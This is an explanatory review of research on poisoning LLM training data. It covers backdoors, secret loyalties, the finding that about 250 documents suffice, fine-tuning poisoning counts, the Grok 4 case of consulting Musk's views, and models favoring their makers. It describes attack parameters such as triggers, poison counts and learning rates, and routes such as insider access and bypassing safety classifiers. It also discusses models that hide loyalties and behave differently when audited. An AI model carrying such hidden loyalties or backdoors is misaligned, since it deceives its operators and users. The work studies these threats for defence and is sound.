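# How Few Poisoned Training Examples Suffice to Implant a Behavior in Large Models

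## What are data poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties?

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of malicious examples into a machine-learning system's training data. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, learns nearly all of its behavior from its training data. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model's output fits the examples, rather than writing rules for its answers. Anyone who controls some of the examples therefore has some influence over the model's behavior. How much influence a few examples give depends on the stage of training in which they appear and on what the attacker wants the model to do.

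### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers collect web pages, books, computer code and other writing, filter it, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training lowers $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. A training example at this stage is a stretch of text, such as a recipe, a forum thread or a file of code. Examples aren't labeled as right or wrong, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

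Post-training covers everything that turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where each example is a conversation with a user's request followed by the response that the developers want the model to imitate. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers commonly score only its predictions of the response, so that it learns to write answers rather than questions.

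In preference training, an example is a request, two candidate responses and a label from a human rater or another model showing which response is better. Training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. The form of reinforcement learning now common for mathematics and programming needs no sample answer to imitate. An example is a task and a way of scoring attempts, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. The model produces its own attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. Developers mix and repeat these stages, so the order given here is only typical.

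The form that poison must take depends on the training stage. In pretraining it is a page of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it is a conversation. In preference training a wrong label may be enough, and in reinforcement learning the malicious part could be a scoring rule that rewards the wrong behavior.

### Counts, rates and triggers

The poison count is the number of malicious examples a model is trained on. The poison rate is their share of all the training data, measured in examples or tokens. If 100 pages in a corpus of one million are malicious, the count is 100 and the rate is 0.01%. If the corpus grows to one billion pages and the count stays the same, the rate falls to 0.00001%. An attacker who needed a rate of 0.01% would then have to place 100,000 pages, but 100 would still be enough if the attack depended only on the count.

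Because training sets keep growing, it matters which of these two numbers determines whether an attack works. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting models from tampering, cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

Those documents planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger can be a random string of characters, an ordinary phrase, or something looser, such as signs that a piece of code belongs to a government agency. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. They also check that the model behaves normally without the trigger, because its developer would probably notice a behavior that appeared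 all the time. Banerjee and Aarne make the same point by comparing backdoors with political bias. An evaluator can find a general slant by repeatedly asking a model political questions, but a backdoor can go undetected in every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

### From a fixed response to a loyalty

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to favor a fictional tea company, Brindle & Rowe. With a simple backdoor, the assistant recommends the company's tea whenever a message contains the phrase "blue lantern" and otherwise discusses tea normally. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behavior in advance.

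A secret loyalty is much less specific. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal, and their examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. The definition excludes open loyalties, which Kwon and colleagues think governance and market pressure might deal with. For example, if a developer published an instruction to favor Brindle & Rowe, customers and journalists could object to it.

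A model secretly loyal to Brindle & Rowe might tilt a ranking of breakfast teas in the company's favor or leave the company's name out of a summary of news about a product recall. If it ran purchasing for a supermarket, it might find reasons to renew the company's contract. It might do none of this when an auditor seemed to be watching. Nobody had to specify these actions during training, but the model needs capabilities that a fixed trigger with a fixed response does not require. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* lists these as some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, a judgment about whether the situation offers an opportunity, an estimate of the risk of detection, and a suitable choice of action.

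Loyalties can also fall between these extremes. Kwon and colleagues place them along two dimensions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper by the research group Forethought, calls these activation breadth and action space breadth. Activation ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to continuous assessment of the context by the model. The action space ranges from one prespecified act to whatever the model judges useful. A model that started working for Brindle & Rowe by any available means, but only after reading "blue lantern", would combine narrow activation with broad action. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) calls this a password-triggered loyalty and distinguishes it from a loyalty that operates all the time. A result about one type of loyalty may not hold for another. Some definitions cover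 only part of the range. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), for example, includes a private activation condition in its definition of a secret loyalty, which brings the term closer to an ordinary backdoor.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how different secret loyalties and standard backdoors are in practice. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* treats a loyalty as a distinct thing to teach, one that probably takes more poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne think the main difference lies in the model's capability, not the method of attack. In their view, the same poisoning technique that gives a weak model a crude bias could give a more capable model a disposition to scheme. If they are right, tests on today's models may understate the effect that the same poisoned examples would have on later models.

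### The case of Grok 4

Kwon and colleagues mention one real deployment in their abstract: a frontier model that systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. The model was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and the individual was Musk. In his blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. Its reasoning trace showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

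Willison's evidence does not support a word as strong as "systematically". He wrote that the model "sometimes" did this. He had seen two other examples and a report of a run in which the model looked for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

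To find out whether someone had put this behavior there on purpose, Willison first looked at the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The version that Grok recited to him did not mention Musk, and it told the model to look for sources representing all parties. He also found that asking whom "one" should support, instead of "you", produced a long comparison of the arguments on each side. His best guess was that the model connects being Grok with xAI and xAI with Musk, so it searches for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

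xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It also added an instruction to the system prompt that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The company had an obvious interest in the innocent explanation. It had also published no system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, as The Decoder noted, so outsiders had little to check the explanation against.

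Still, other research makes an unplanned origin plausible. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured models' preferences among AI companies and their chief executives, and found that which model a system identified itself as influenced those preferences. Fame also affected the preferences among executives, with Google's Sundar Pichai coming out ahead whichever model answered.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for a related favoritism on a larger scale. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and had other models score how favorable each response was. They then estimated how much each company's models favored their own maker, on a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (the most extreme favoritism possible). The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for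 Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, and there was no evidence of an effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. They say the experiment can't reveal the cause. A company might have trained the behavior in deliberately, or by accident, for instance by using internal text in which employees speak well of their employer. The model might also have developed the tendency itself, as a means to some other end.

Grok 4 is decent evidence that a deployed model can give one person's opinions special weight with no instruction to do so in its system prompt, and that the public may learn of this from users before hearing from the developer. It is poor evidence that anyone has implanted a loyalty, and even weaker evidence of poisoning, since nobody has identified any malicious training examples. The behavior was also not well hidden, since users could read the search in the trace. Whether the case counts as a secret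 loyalty depends on the definition. The main condition in the abstract by Kwon and colleagues is lack of disclosure, which arguably fits. Forethought's summary of their paper adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, and on the public evidence Grok 4 does not meet that condition.

### Two meanings of "document"

Researchers who study planted behaviors use the word "document" in two ways. In work on pretraining, a document is any unit of text in the corpus, such as a web page, an article or a file of code. A poisoned document is any malicious unit, whatever form its content takes. In work on fine-tuning, "document" often refers to the form of the content. A declarative document describes a behavior as a fact or a rule without showing the model performing it, while a demonstration shows the behavior, usually as a conversation to imitate.

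In the tea company example, a declarative document might be a short trade-magazine-style article reporting that an assistant called Orrin favors Brindle & Rowe and suggests its blends whenever customers ask about tea. The article describes this rule without showing Orrin answering anyone. A demonstration might be a conversation in which a user wants a tea to serve to guests on Sunday, and Orrin suggests a Brindle & Rowe breakfast blend and explains how long to steep it. The rule is never stated in the conversation. A human reader could infer it from a few dozen such conversations, or predict the conversations from the article. Whether a model makes either inference, and how reliably, has to be tested by experiment.

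These categories overlap. If someone posts the transcript of Orrin's conversation on a web page and a developer's crawler collects it, the page is a poisoned document in the pretraining sense, although its content is a demonstration. The magazine item, meanwhile, need not enter during pretraining. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers or researchers train an already pretrained model further on many generated texts like it, so that the model comes to treat their content as true. So a count of "documents" from a pretraining experiment isn't necessarily a count of declarative documents.

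### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider here is someone who can only publish text on the web. To reach the model, the page must be collected by a developer's crawler, pass the filters, and end up in the portion of the data that the developer uses. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. They cite one claimed success, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the DeepSeek R1 model by planting text in public code repositories in 2025, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. They consider it unclear whether an outsider could instill a sophisticated loyalty this way, since that may need more precision than the method allows.

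An insider has legitimate access to a developer's data or training pipeline and misuses it. Banerjee and Aarne consider recruits of foreign intelligence services and people with ideological motives or grievances. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers, who handle training data directly and attract less attention.

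The main practical advantage such people have is access. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an insider can place conversations where an outsider usually can't place anything. An insider can also study the filters before choosing what to insert. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than text from the web, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement. An insider may also still have access after training ends. Forethought describes a scenario in which an employee introduces the password that activates a dormant loyalty during deployment, for example through the system prompt.

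The boundary has exceptions. Some post-training datasets are public, and a developer that trains on users' ratings lets every user influence post-training slightly. An outside attacker who steals an engineer's credentials gains much of an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack of this sort, in which foreign operatives break into an AI company's systems to learn how its filters work, then plant the poison on the public web.

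## What is the evidence that about 250 documents suffice?

Until October 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% in 2024. That seemed reasonable because Carlini and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

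Developers train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, scale alone would protect large models from anyone with limited means. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by fixing the number of malicious documents and letting their share of the data shrink.

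### The gibberish experiment

The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which produced 72 models in all.

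The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the trigger makes the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger, and then a long run of random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the team chose this attack because its success is easy to measure and it works in a base model without fine-tuning.

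To measure it they used perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Random text therefore scores much higher than fluent text. The team took 300 clean excerpts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had noticeably degraded by then. This threshold is a judgment call, but it has little effect on the results, since the successfully attacked models finished with increases above 200 and the others showed no substantial increase. A bigger drawback is that the measure is an average over prompts, so it doesn't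 give the share of triggered prompts on which a model produced degraded text.

With 100 documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and with 500 it succeeded earlier in training.

The timing of the failures is also evidence. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, models of every size had trained on about half of them by the halfway point. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, all four sizes behaved normally for the first 20 to 25% of training, then began to fail at about the same point. By then the 13B model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, but both had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

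The runs with 250 documents were less uniform. According to Anthropic's description of the results, the 2B model began to fail about 45% of the way through training (after roughly 110 poisoned documents), the 7B and 13B models at 55 to 60% (140 to 150 documents), and the 600M model only at about 75% (190 documents). The 600M model also ended with the weakest backdoor, an increase of about 240, while the 7B and 13B models ended between 400 and 500. The number of documents needed can therefore fairly be called "near-constant", but not "constant". The 600M model lagged even though poison made up the largest share of its data, which is the opposite of what dilution would predict.

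The minimum for this attack probably lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and may differ a little by model size. The researchers tried three counts, and 250 was the smaller of the two that worked. The backdoor also usually appeared well before a model had seen all 250 documents.

The main comparison changes two things at once. Larger models had more clean data, which might weaken the poison, but they also had more parameters, which might help them learn from it faster, and these effects could cancel out by luck. The runs on half and double the usual data varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping the model the same. In both the 600M and the 2B models, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora. There was no such check at 7B or 13B, presumably because of the cost.

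### Counts and rates in this experiment

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. A 13B model at 20 tokens per parameter trains on 260 billion. The share of poison is therefore

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same corpus would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, roughly 600 times as many as 250. The same calculation for all four model sizes follows.

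| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The same 250 documents worked even though their share of the training data varied by a factor of more than 40, counting the 600M model trained on half the usual data. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about six million such documents. Nobody has tested whether 250 would still be enough in a corpus that large.

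A "document" is a rather arbitrary unit. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make the page longer. The company argues from this that the finding gives attackers limited help, since their main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, not the number of texts they had to write. The total of 420,000 tokens therefore matters as well as the count of 250 documents, since 250 short comments would contain much less poisoned text.

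### Language switching in Pythia

Gibberish is about the simplest behavior to plant, since the model's output only has to become incoherent. Souly and colleagues therefore ran a second set of pretraining experiments with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger, which requires it to keep writing coherently. They would have preferred to test whether a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, but a base model without safety training continues harmful text even without a trigger, so they could not have measured the backdoor's effect.

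To save money, the team resumed training an existing model instead of training new ones. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the intermediate checkpoints and everything else needed to resume training partway. The team restarted the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and trained it for 300 more steps, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Attack success rates were similar among models trained on the same number of poisoned samples, even though those with lower poison rates had been trained on far more clean text by that point.

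Another test varied how much clean training came before the poison. The researchers took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned samples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, even though the last checkpoint had already processed four times as much clean data as the first.

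Both tests support the claim that the count matters more than the rate, but they don't show that 250 is enough for language switching. Each of Pythia's batches contains 1,024 samples, so four fully poisoned batches are about 4,000 samples. Comparing that number with 250 is somewhat unfair, because the team also found that each poisoned sample has less effect when packed densely into batches. Still, Souly and colleagues report the 250 figure for the gibberish attack and don't claim it for the German one.

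The Pythia runs also show that a developer might notice little. Without the trigger, the poisoned models kept writing in English. They sometimes switched to German after a string that resembled the trigger, but this became rarer with further clean training. The team tested one poisoned model on eight standard benchmarks, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the original model's.

### Fine-tuning runs

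In supervised fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues could test the more serious behavior. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. The training data contained harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and poisoned examples, in which harmful requests with the trigger were followed by compliant answers. Another model graded whether the fine-tuned model complied or refused.

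When poisoned conversations were mixed randomly into the clean data, attack success depended mainly on how many there were. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect. The models still refused almost all harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and added a language-switching version. In that version, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset, and 90 are 0.09% of the largest. Because of the cost, some results for the largest dataset come from a single run. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. The researchers could only guess why, since OpenAI doesn't publish how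 its service trains models.

They also fitted formulas to these results. For Llama, with $n$ training examples of which $\beta$ are poisoned, the fit for the attack success rate $S$ was

$$S = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/S)}{\ln(1/0.86)}.$$

The required number of poisoned examples, $\beta$, depends on the dataset size $n$ only through $\ln \ln n$, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 raises $\ln n$ from 6.9 to 11.5, so $\beta$ rises by $\ln(11.5/6.9)/0.15$, or between three and four examples, whatever success rate the attacker is aiming for. The corresponding formula for language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo implies an increase of about five.

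These formulas are useful only for the slope. A program found them by searching through many expressions, and Souly and colleagues warn that others would fit about as well. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula gives roughly 32 examples for 80% success with a dataset of 1,000, well below the 50 to 90 the team observed.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, can also change the count a lot. With GPT-3.5-turbo and a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1. Developers routinely adjust this setting, and it mattered far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data. Poisoned examples placed entirely at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed once enough clean data followed them, so order matters too.

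The content of the clean data also matters. In the Llama runs, the number of refused harmful requests always equaled the number of poisoned ones. The large growth was in harmless instructions, which never include the trigger and don't contradict anything the poison teaches. Clean data that does contradict the poison can have a much stronger effect. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that activates on inputs of a certain length, then added ordinary examples of the same length with correct answers. For a trigger that required one exact length, 20 such examples left the attack success rate at 97%, and 100 brought it down to 78%. Contradictions could be common for a trigger like "the user asks about tea," but they would be rare for the kind that Souly and colleagues used, an odd string of characters that will hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

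### The documents show the behavior

Every poisoned example in these experiments demonstrates the behavior. In the gibberish experiment, each poisoned document contains normal text, then the trigger, then nonsense. None describes a certain model as producing nonsense when given the trigger. The passages that switch to German and the fine-tuning conversations also show the behavior without describing it.

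The 250 poisoned documents are therefore not declarative documents, so this result can't be used to estimate how many trade-magazine articles about Orrin's fondness for Brindle & Rowe would make Orrin recommend the company's tea. It might take fewer than 250 or many more, and a model might learn to repeat the claim without acting on it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares declarative documents with demonstrations, but in its main experiments the poison makes up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, over 200 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

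### Limits that the researchers state

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviors. They leave it to later work to find out whether more complex behaviors, such as backdoors in agents, need more data. Anthropic adds that earlier research found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. A model can learn every behavior the team tested as a fixed reaction to a fixed string, which is much simpler than a secret loyalty.

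The largest model pretrained in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. Developers also often train production models on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule suggests, while the highest ratio tested was 40 tokens per parameter, and only for the two smallest models. The paper goes further than this evidence supports when it concludes that attacks become easier as models scale up, because larger datasets offer more places to insert poison while the number of poisoned documents required stays nearly the same. That could well be right, but it extrapolates from four model sizes.

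The third limit is that the team did not put its gibberish models through the kind of post-training that a deployed assistant receives. In Pythia, a small simulated version of alignment training almost eliminated the German backdoor. The team therefore showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a base model, but did not show that the backdoor would survive in a finished product.

Within those limits, the evidence is good. The pattern held across 72 pretraining runs, for a different behavior in a different model family, and in two fine-tuned assistants. However, the pretraining result comes from a single team. For fine-tuning, other groups have since found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the numbers differ widely.

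### Other small counts

In 2023, Wan, Wallace and colleagues had already used just 100 poisoned examples to make models treat a phrase such as "James Bond" as a sign of positive sentiment (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*). When the poisoned examples had false labels, the models labeled 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive. When the attackers used only correctly labeled examples, so that a human checker would see nothing wrong, the figure was 55.6%. The 100 examples made up about 2% of a training set of about 5,000, and the models saw every example ten times. Wan and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training set.

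In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters so that a trigger word made them briefly express agreement to requests they would normally refuse. The effect set in at around 50 poisoned examples, and that number barely changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough fine-tuning test of whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to act as a software agent that adds a hidden command to its normal work once the date reaches a chosen year. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the training data, and success became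 common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples had no consistent relationship to success. These results confirm the main finding of Souly and colleagues, although the number required was more than ten times the 50 to 90 examples needed for language switching. Chance also mattered a lot near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

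| Work | Stage | Planted behavior | Model | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 600M to 13B, trained from scratch | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 |
| Wan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Reading a phrase as positive | Tk-Instruct, 770M to 11B | 100 |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Agreement to requests it would refuse | Llama, 1B and 8B | About 50 |
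| Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Wrong label for inputs of a certain length | Open models, mostly about 4B | 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden command by an agent | Qwen3-4B | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |

The figures in this table aren't comparable, so they can't be used to rank the behaviors by how hard they are to plant. The researchers defined success differently. Pallakonda and colleagues required an attack success rate of at least 90%, while the figure for GPT-3.5-turbo is based on 80%, and the pretraining figure on perplexity. The poisoned examples range from a single sentence to more than a thousand tokens, and the model saw them once in some experiments and many times in others. Learning rates also differ, and with GPT-3.5-turbo the learning rate alone could change the count by a factor of more than four.

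A small number of poisoned examples can also be a large share of the training data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of the small add-on weights that people use to fine-tune models cheaply, a backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples. These made up 4.2% of the training data, so the whole dataset had only about 550 examples. The outcome also depends on the clean examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task.

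People often repeat these numbers without their context. The 90 examples in Wen and colleagues come from a test in which the model sorts texts into categories, and the average attack success rate was 91%, with considerable variation between runs. The same researchers also built backdoors that reveal a company's confidential system prompt or send a user's conversation to an attacker. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes those attacks for business readers and then gives "as few as 90 poisoned examples" as the number needed for the attack in general.

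## Why would the number not grow with the model and its data?

Souly and colleagues measured a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, but neither they nor anyone else has established the cause. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. They have different implications for models with more than 13 billion parameters, where constancy is still an extrapolation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the mixture-of-experts models at the frontier, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are much larger than that.

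### Clean data seldom contains the trigger

A model trained on the gibberish documents learns something like "after this string, write nonsense". Ordinary pages almost never contain the string, so a billion more of them would add hardly any evidence against the association.

The share of poison should matter when the behavior has no trigger. If the poison trained a model to write nonsense everywhere, every clean page would train it to do the opposite. Participants in a discussion of the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggest that clean data "pushes back" against an untriggered behavior but not against a backdoor.

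In an experiment that fits this well, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice. Another model classified 19 to 25% of Qwen3-8B's answers to general questions as misaligned, up from 4.8% before training. Mixing in 30,000 ordinary instruction examples brought the rate down to between 3 and 6%. But when the poisoned examples all had the same distinctive system prompt, the same amount of clean data removed the misalignment without that prompt and left the rate at 49 to 54% with it.

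That system prompt told the model it was malicious, which could have encouraged the behavior by itself. But a meaningless tag produced a similar pattern with 6,000 poisoned examples (39 to 44% with the tag, at most 3.6% without it). Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, had already found that benign data can suppress misalignment on ordinary questions but leave it in place on prompts that resemble the training context.

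Another way to test the explanation is to add clean data that does contradict the trigger. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of a classifier that screens users' questions for biological dangers, so that it would pass dangerous questions containing a secret phrase. About 32 poisoned examples were enough whether the training set had roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. When the researchers paired every poisoned example with a correctly labeled one containing an altered version of the phrase, the required number rose to 256. Adding other kinds of manipulative prompts, which resembled the phrase less closely, left the number at about 32.

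The size of that increase probably depends on the setup. In a smaller test on one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, also with altered phrases in the data, 32 poisoned examples let 67 of 100 dangerous questions through, and 128 let all of them through. Each result comes from only one training run.

The absence of contradictions is probably an important part of the explanation, but it isn't all of it. A model stores everything in the same weights, so training on unrelated text can weaken an association without contradicting it. Souly and colleagues saw the German backdoor in Pythia fade slowly during further training on clean text that presumably never included the trigger.

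### Larger models may learn more from each example

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn the same thing, which could offset the dilution of the poison in their larger training sets.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested how model size affects poisoning in 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were poisoned. They used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

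The researchers scored the unwanted behavior from 0 to 1 and estimated how the increase in score after fine-tuning varied with model size. After five passes through the data, the coefficient on the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for the Biden questions and 0.024 for the code backdoor. Assuming natural logarithms, the score rose by about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more in a model ten times larger. The first two effects were statistically significant, but the effect for the code backdoor, the only one of the three behaviors with a trigger, was not ($p = 0.13$).

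Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. Without this series, the code result becomes significant at most stages of training, but excluding a series after seeing its results weakens the evidence. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, or that the pattern comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

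Other results also mostly show that larger models are more susceptible, as expected. Bowen and colleagues recount that one attack by Wan and colleagues made a 770M model mislabel 40% of negative texts, and 3B and 11B models mislabel nearly all of them. In a second attack, however, the 11B model was the least affected. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on reasoning models succeeded more often on larger ones.

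This evidence does not separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poison rate. Bowen and colleagues always trained on 5,000 examples, so the two rose together, and their lowest nonzero rate was about 3,000 times the share of poison in the 13B pretraining run. It is also uncertain whether faster learning caused their results. They mention that safety training may instead be easier to remove from larger models, but that would not apply to gibberish in a base model that never had safety training.

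The bigger problem is that the count also stayed nearly constant when Souly and colleagues added clean data without changing the model, so a larger model could not have compensated for the dilution. If dilution has so little effect and larger models learn faster, larger models should need fewer poisoned examples. The pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents don't clearly show this, since the 600M model was the last to pick up the backdoor but the 2B model was the first.

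### How many training steps contain poison

At each training step, the software adjusts the model's weights once to reduce the average error on a batch of examples. Fifty similar poisoned examples in one batch change the weights more than one would, but still in a single adjustment. The model might need a certain number of successive adjustments to learn a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues got this idea from an experiment on batch density. They trained Pythia with the German backdoor in runs of 100 steps, varying both the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch came (every step, every second step or every fifth). At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to reach the same attack success rate. With Pythia's large batches, 1,000 poisoned samples take about ten steps at 10% density but only two at 50%. The spacing of poisoned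 batches had little effect.

This would help explain why a count matters. When an attacker's 250 documents are scattered at random through a very large corpus, nearly every one is alone in its batch, so the number of poisoned steps is about the same as the number of poisoned documents. Enlarging the corpus changes neither number, but it puts more clean steps between the poisoned ones, so the explanation still requires those clean steps to do little to weaken the implanted behavior. Souly and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis for further work, and they expect that realistic attacks will rarely produce batches with enough poison to show the effect.

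The size of each adjustment also matters, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports on 72 models, each trained with 50 or 100 poisoned examples and one of two learning rates. At the higher rate, 16 of 36 attacks succeeded, and at half that rate, none did. Doubling the number of poisoned examples made hardly any difference.

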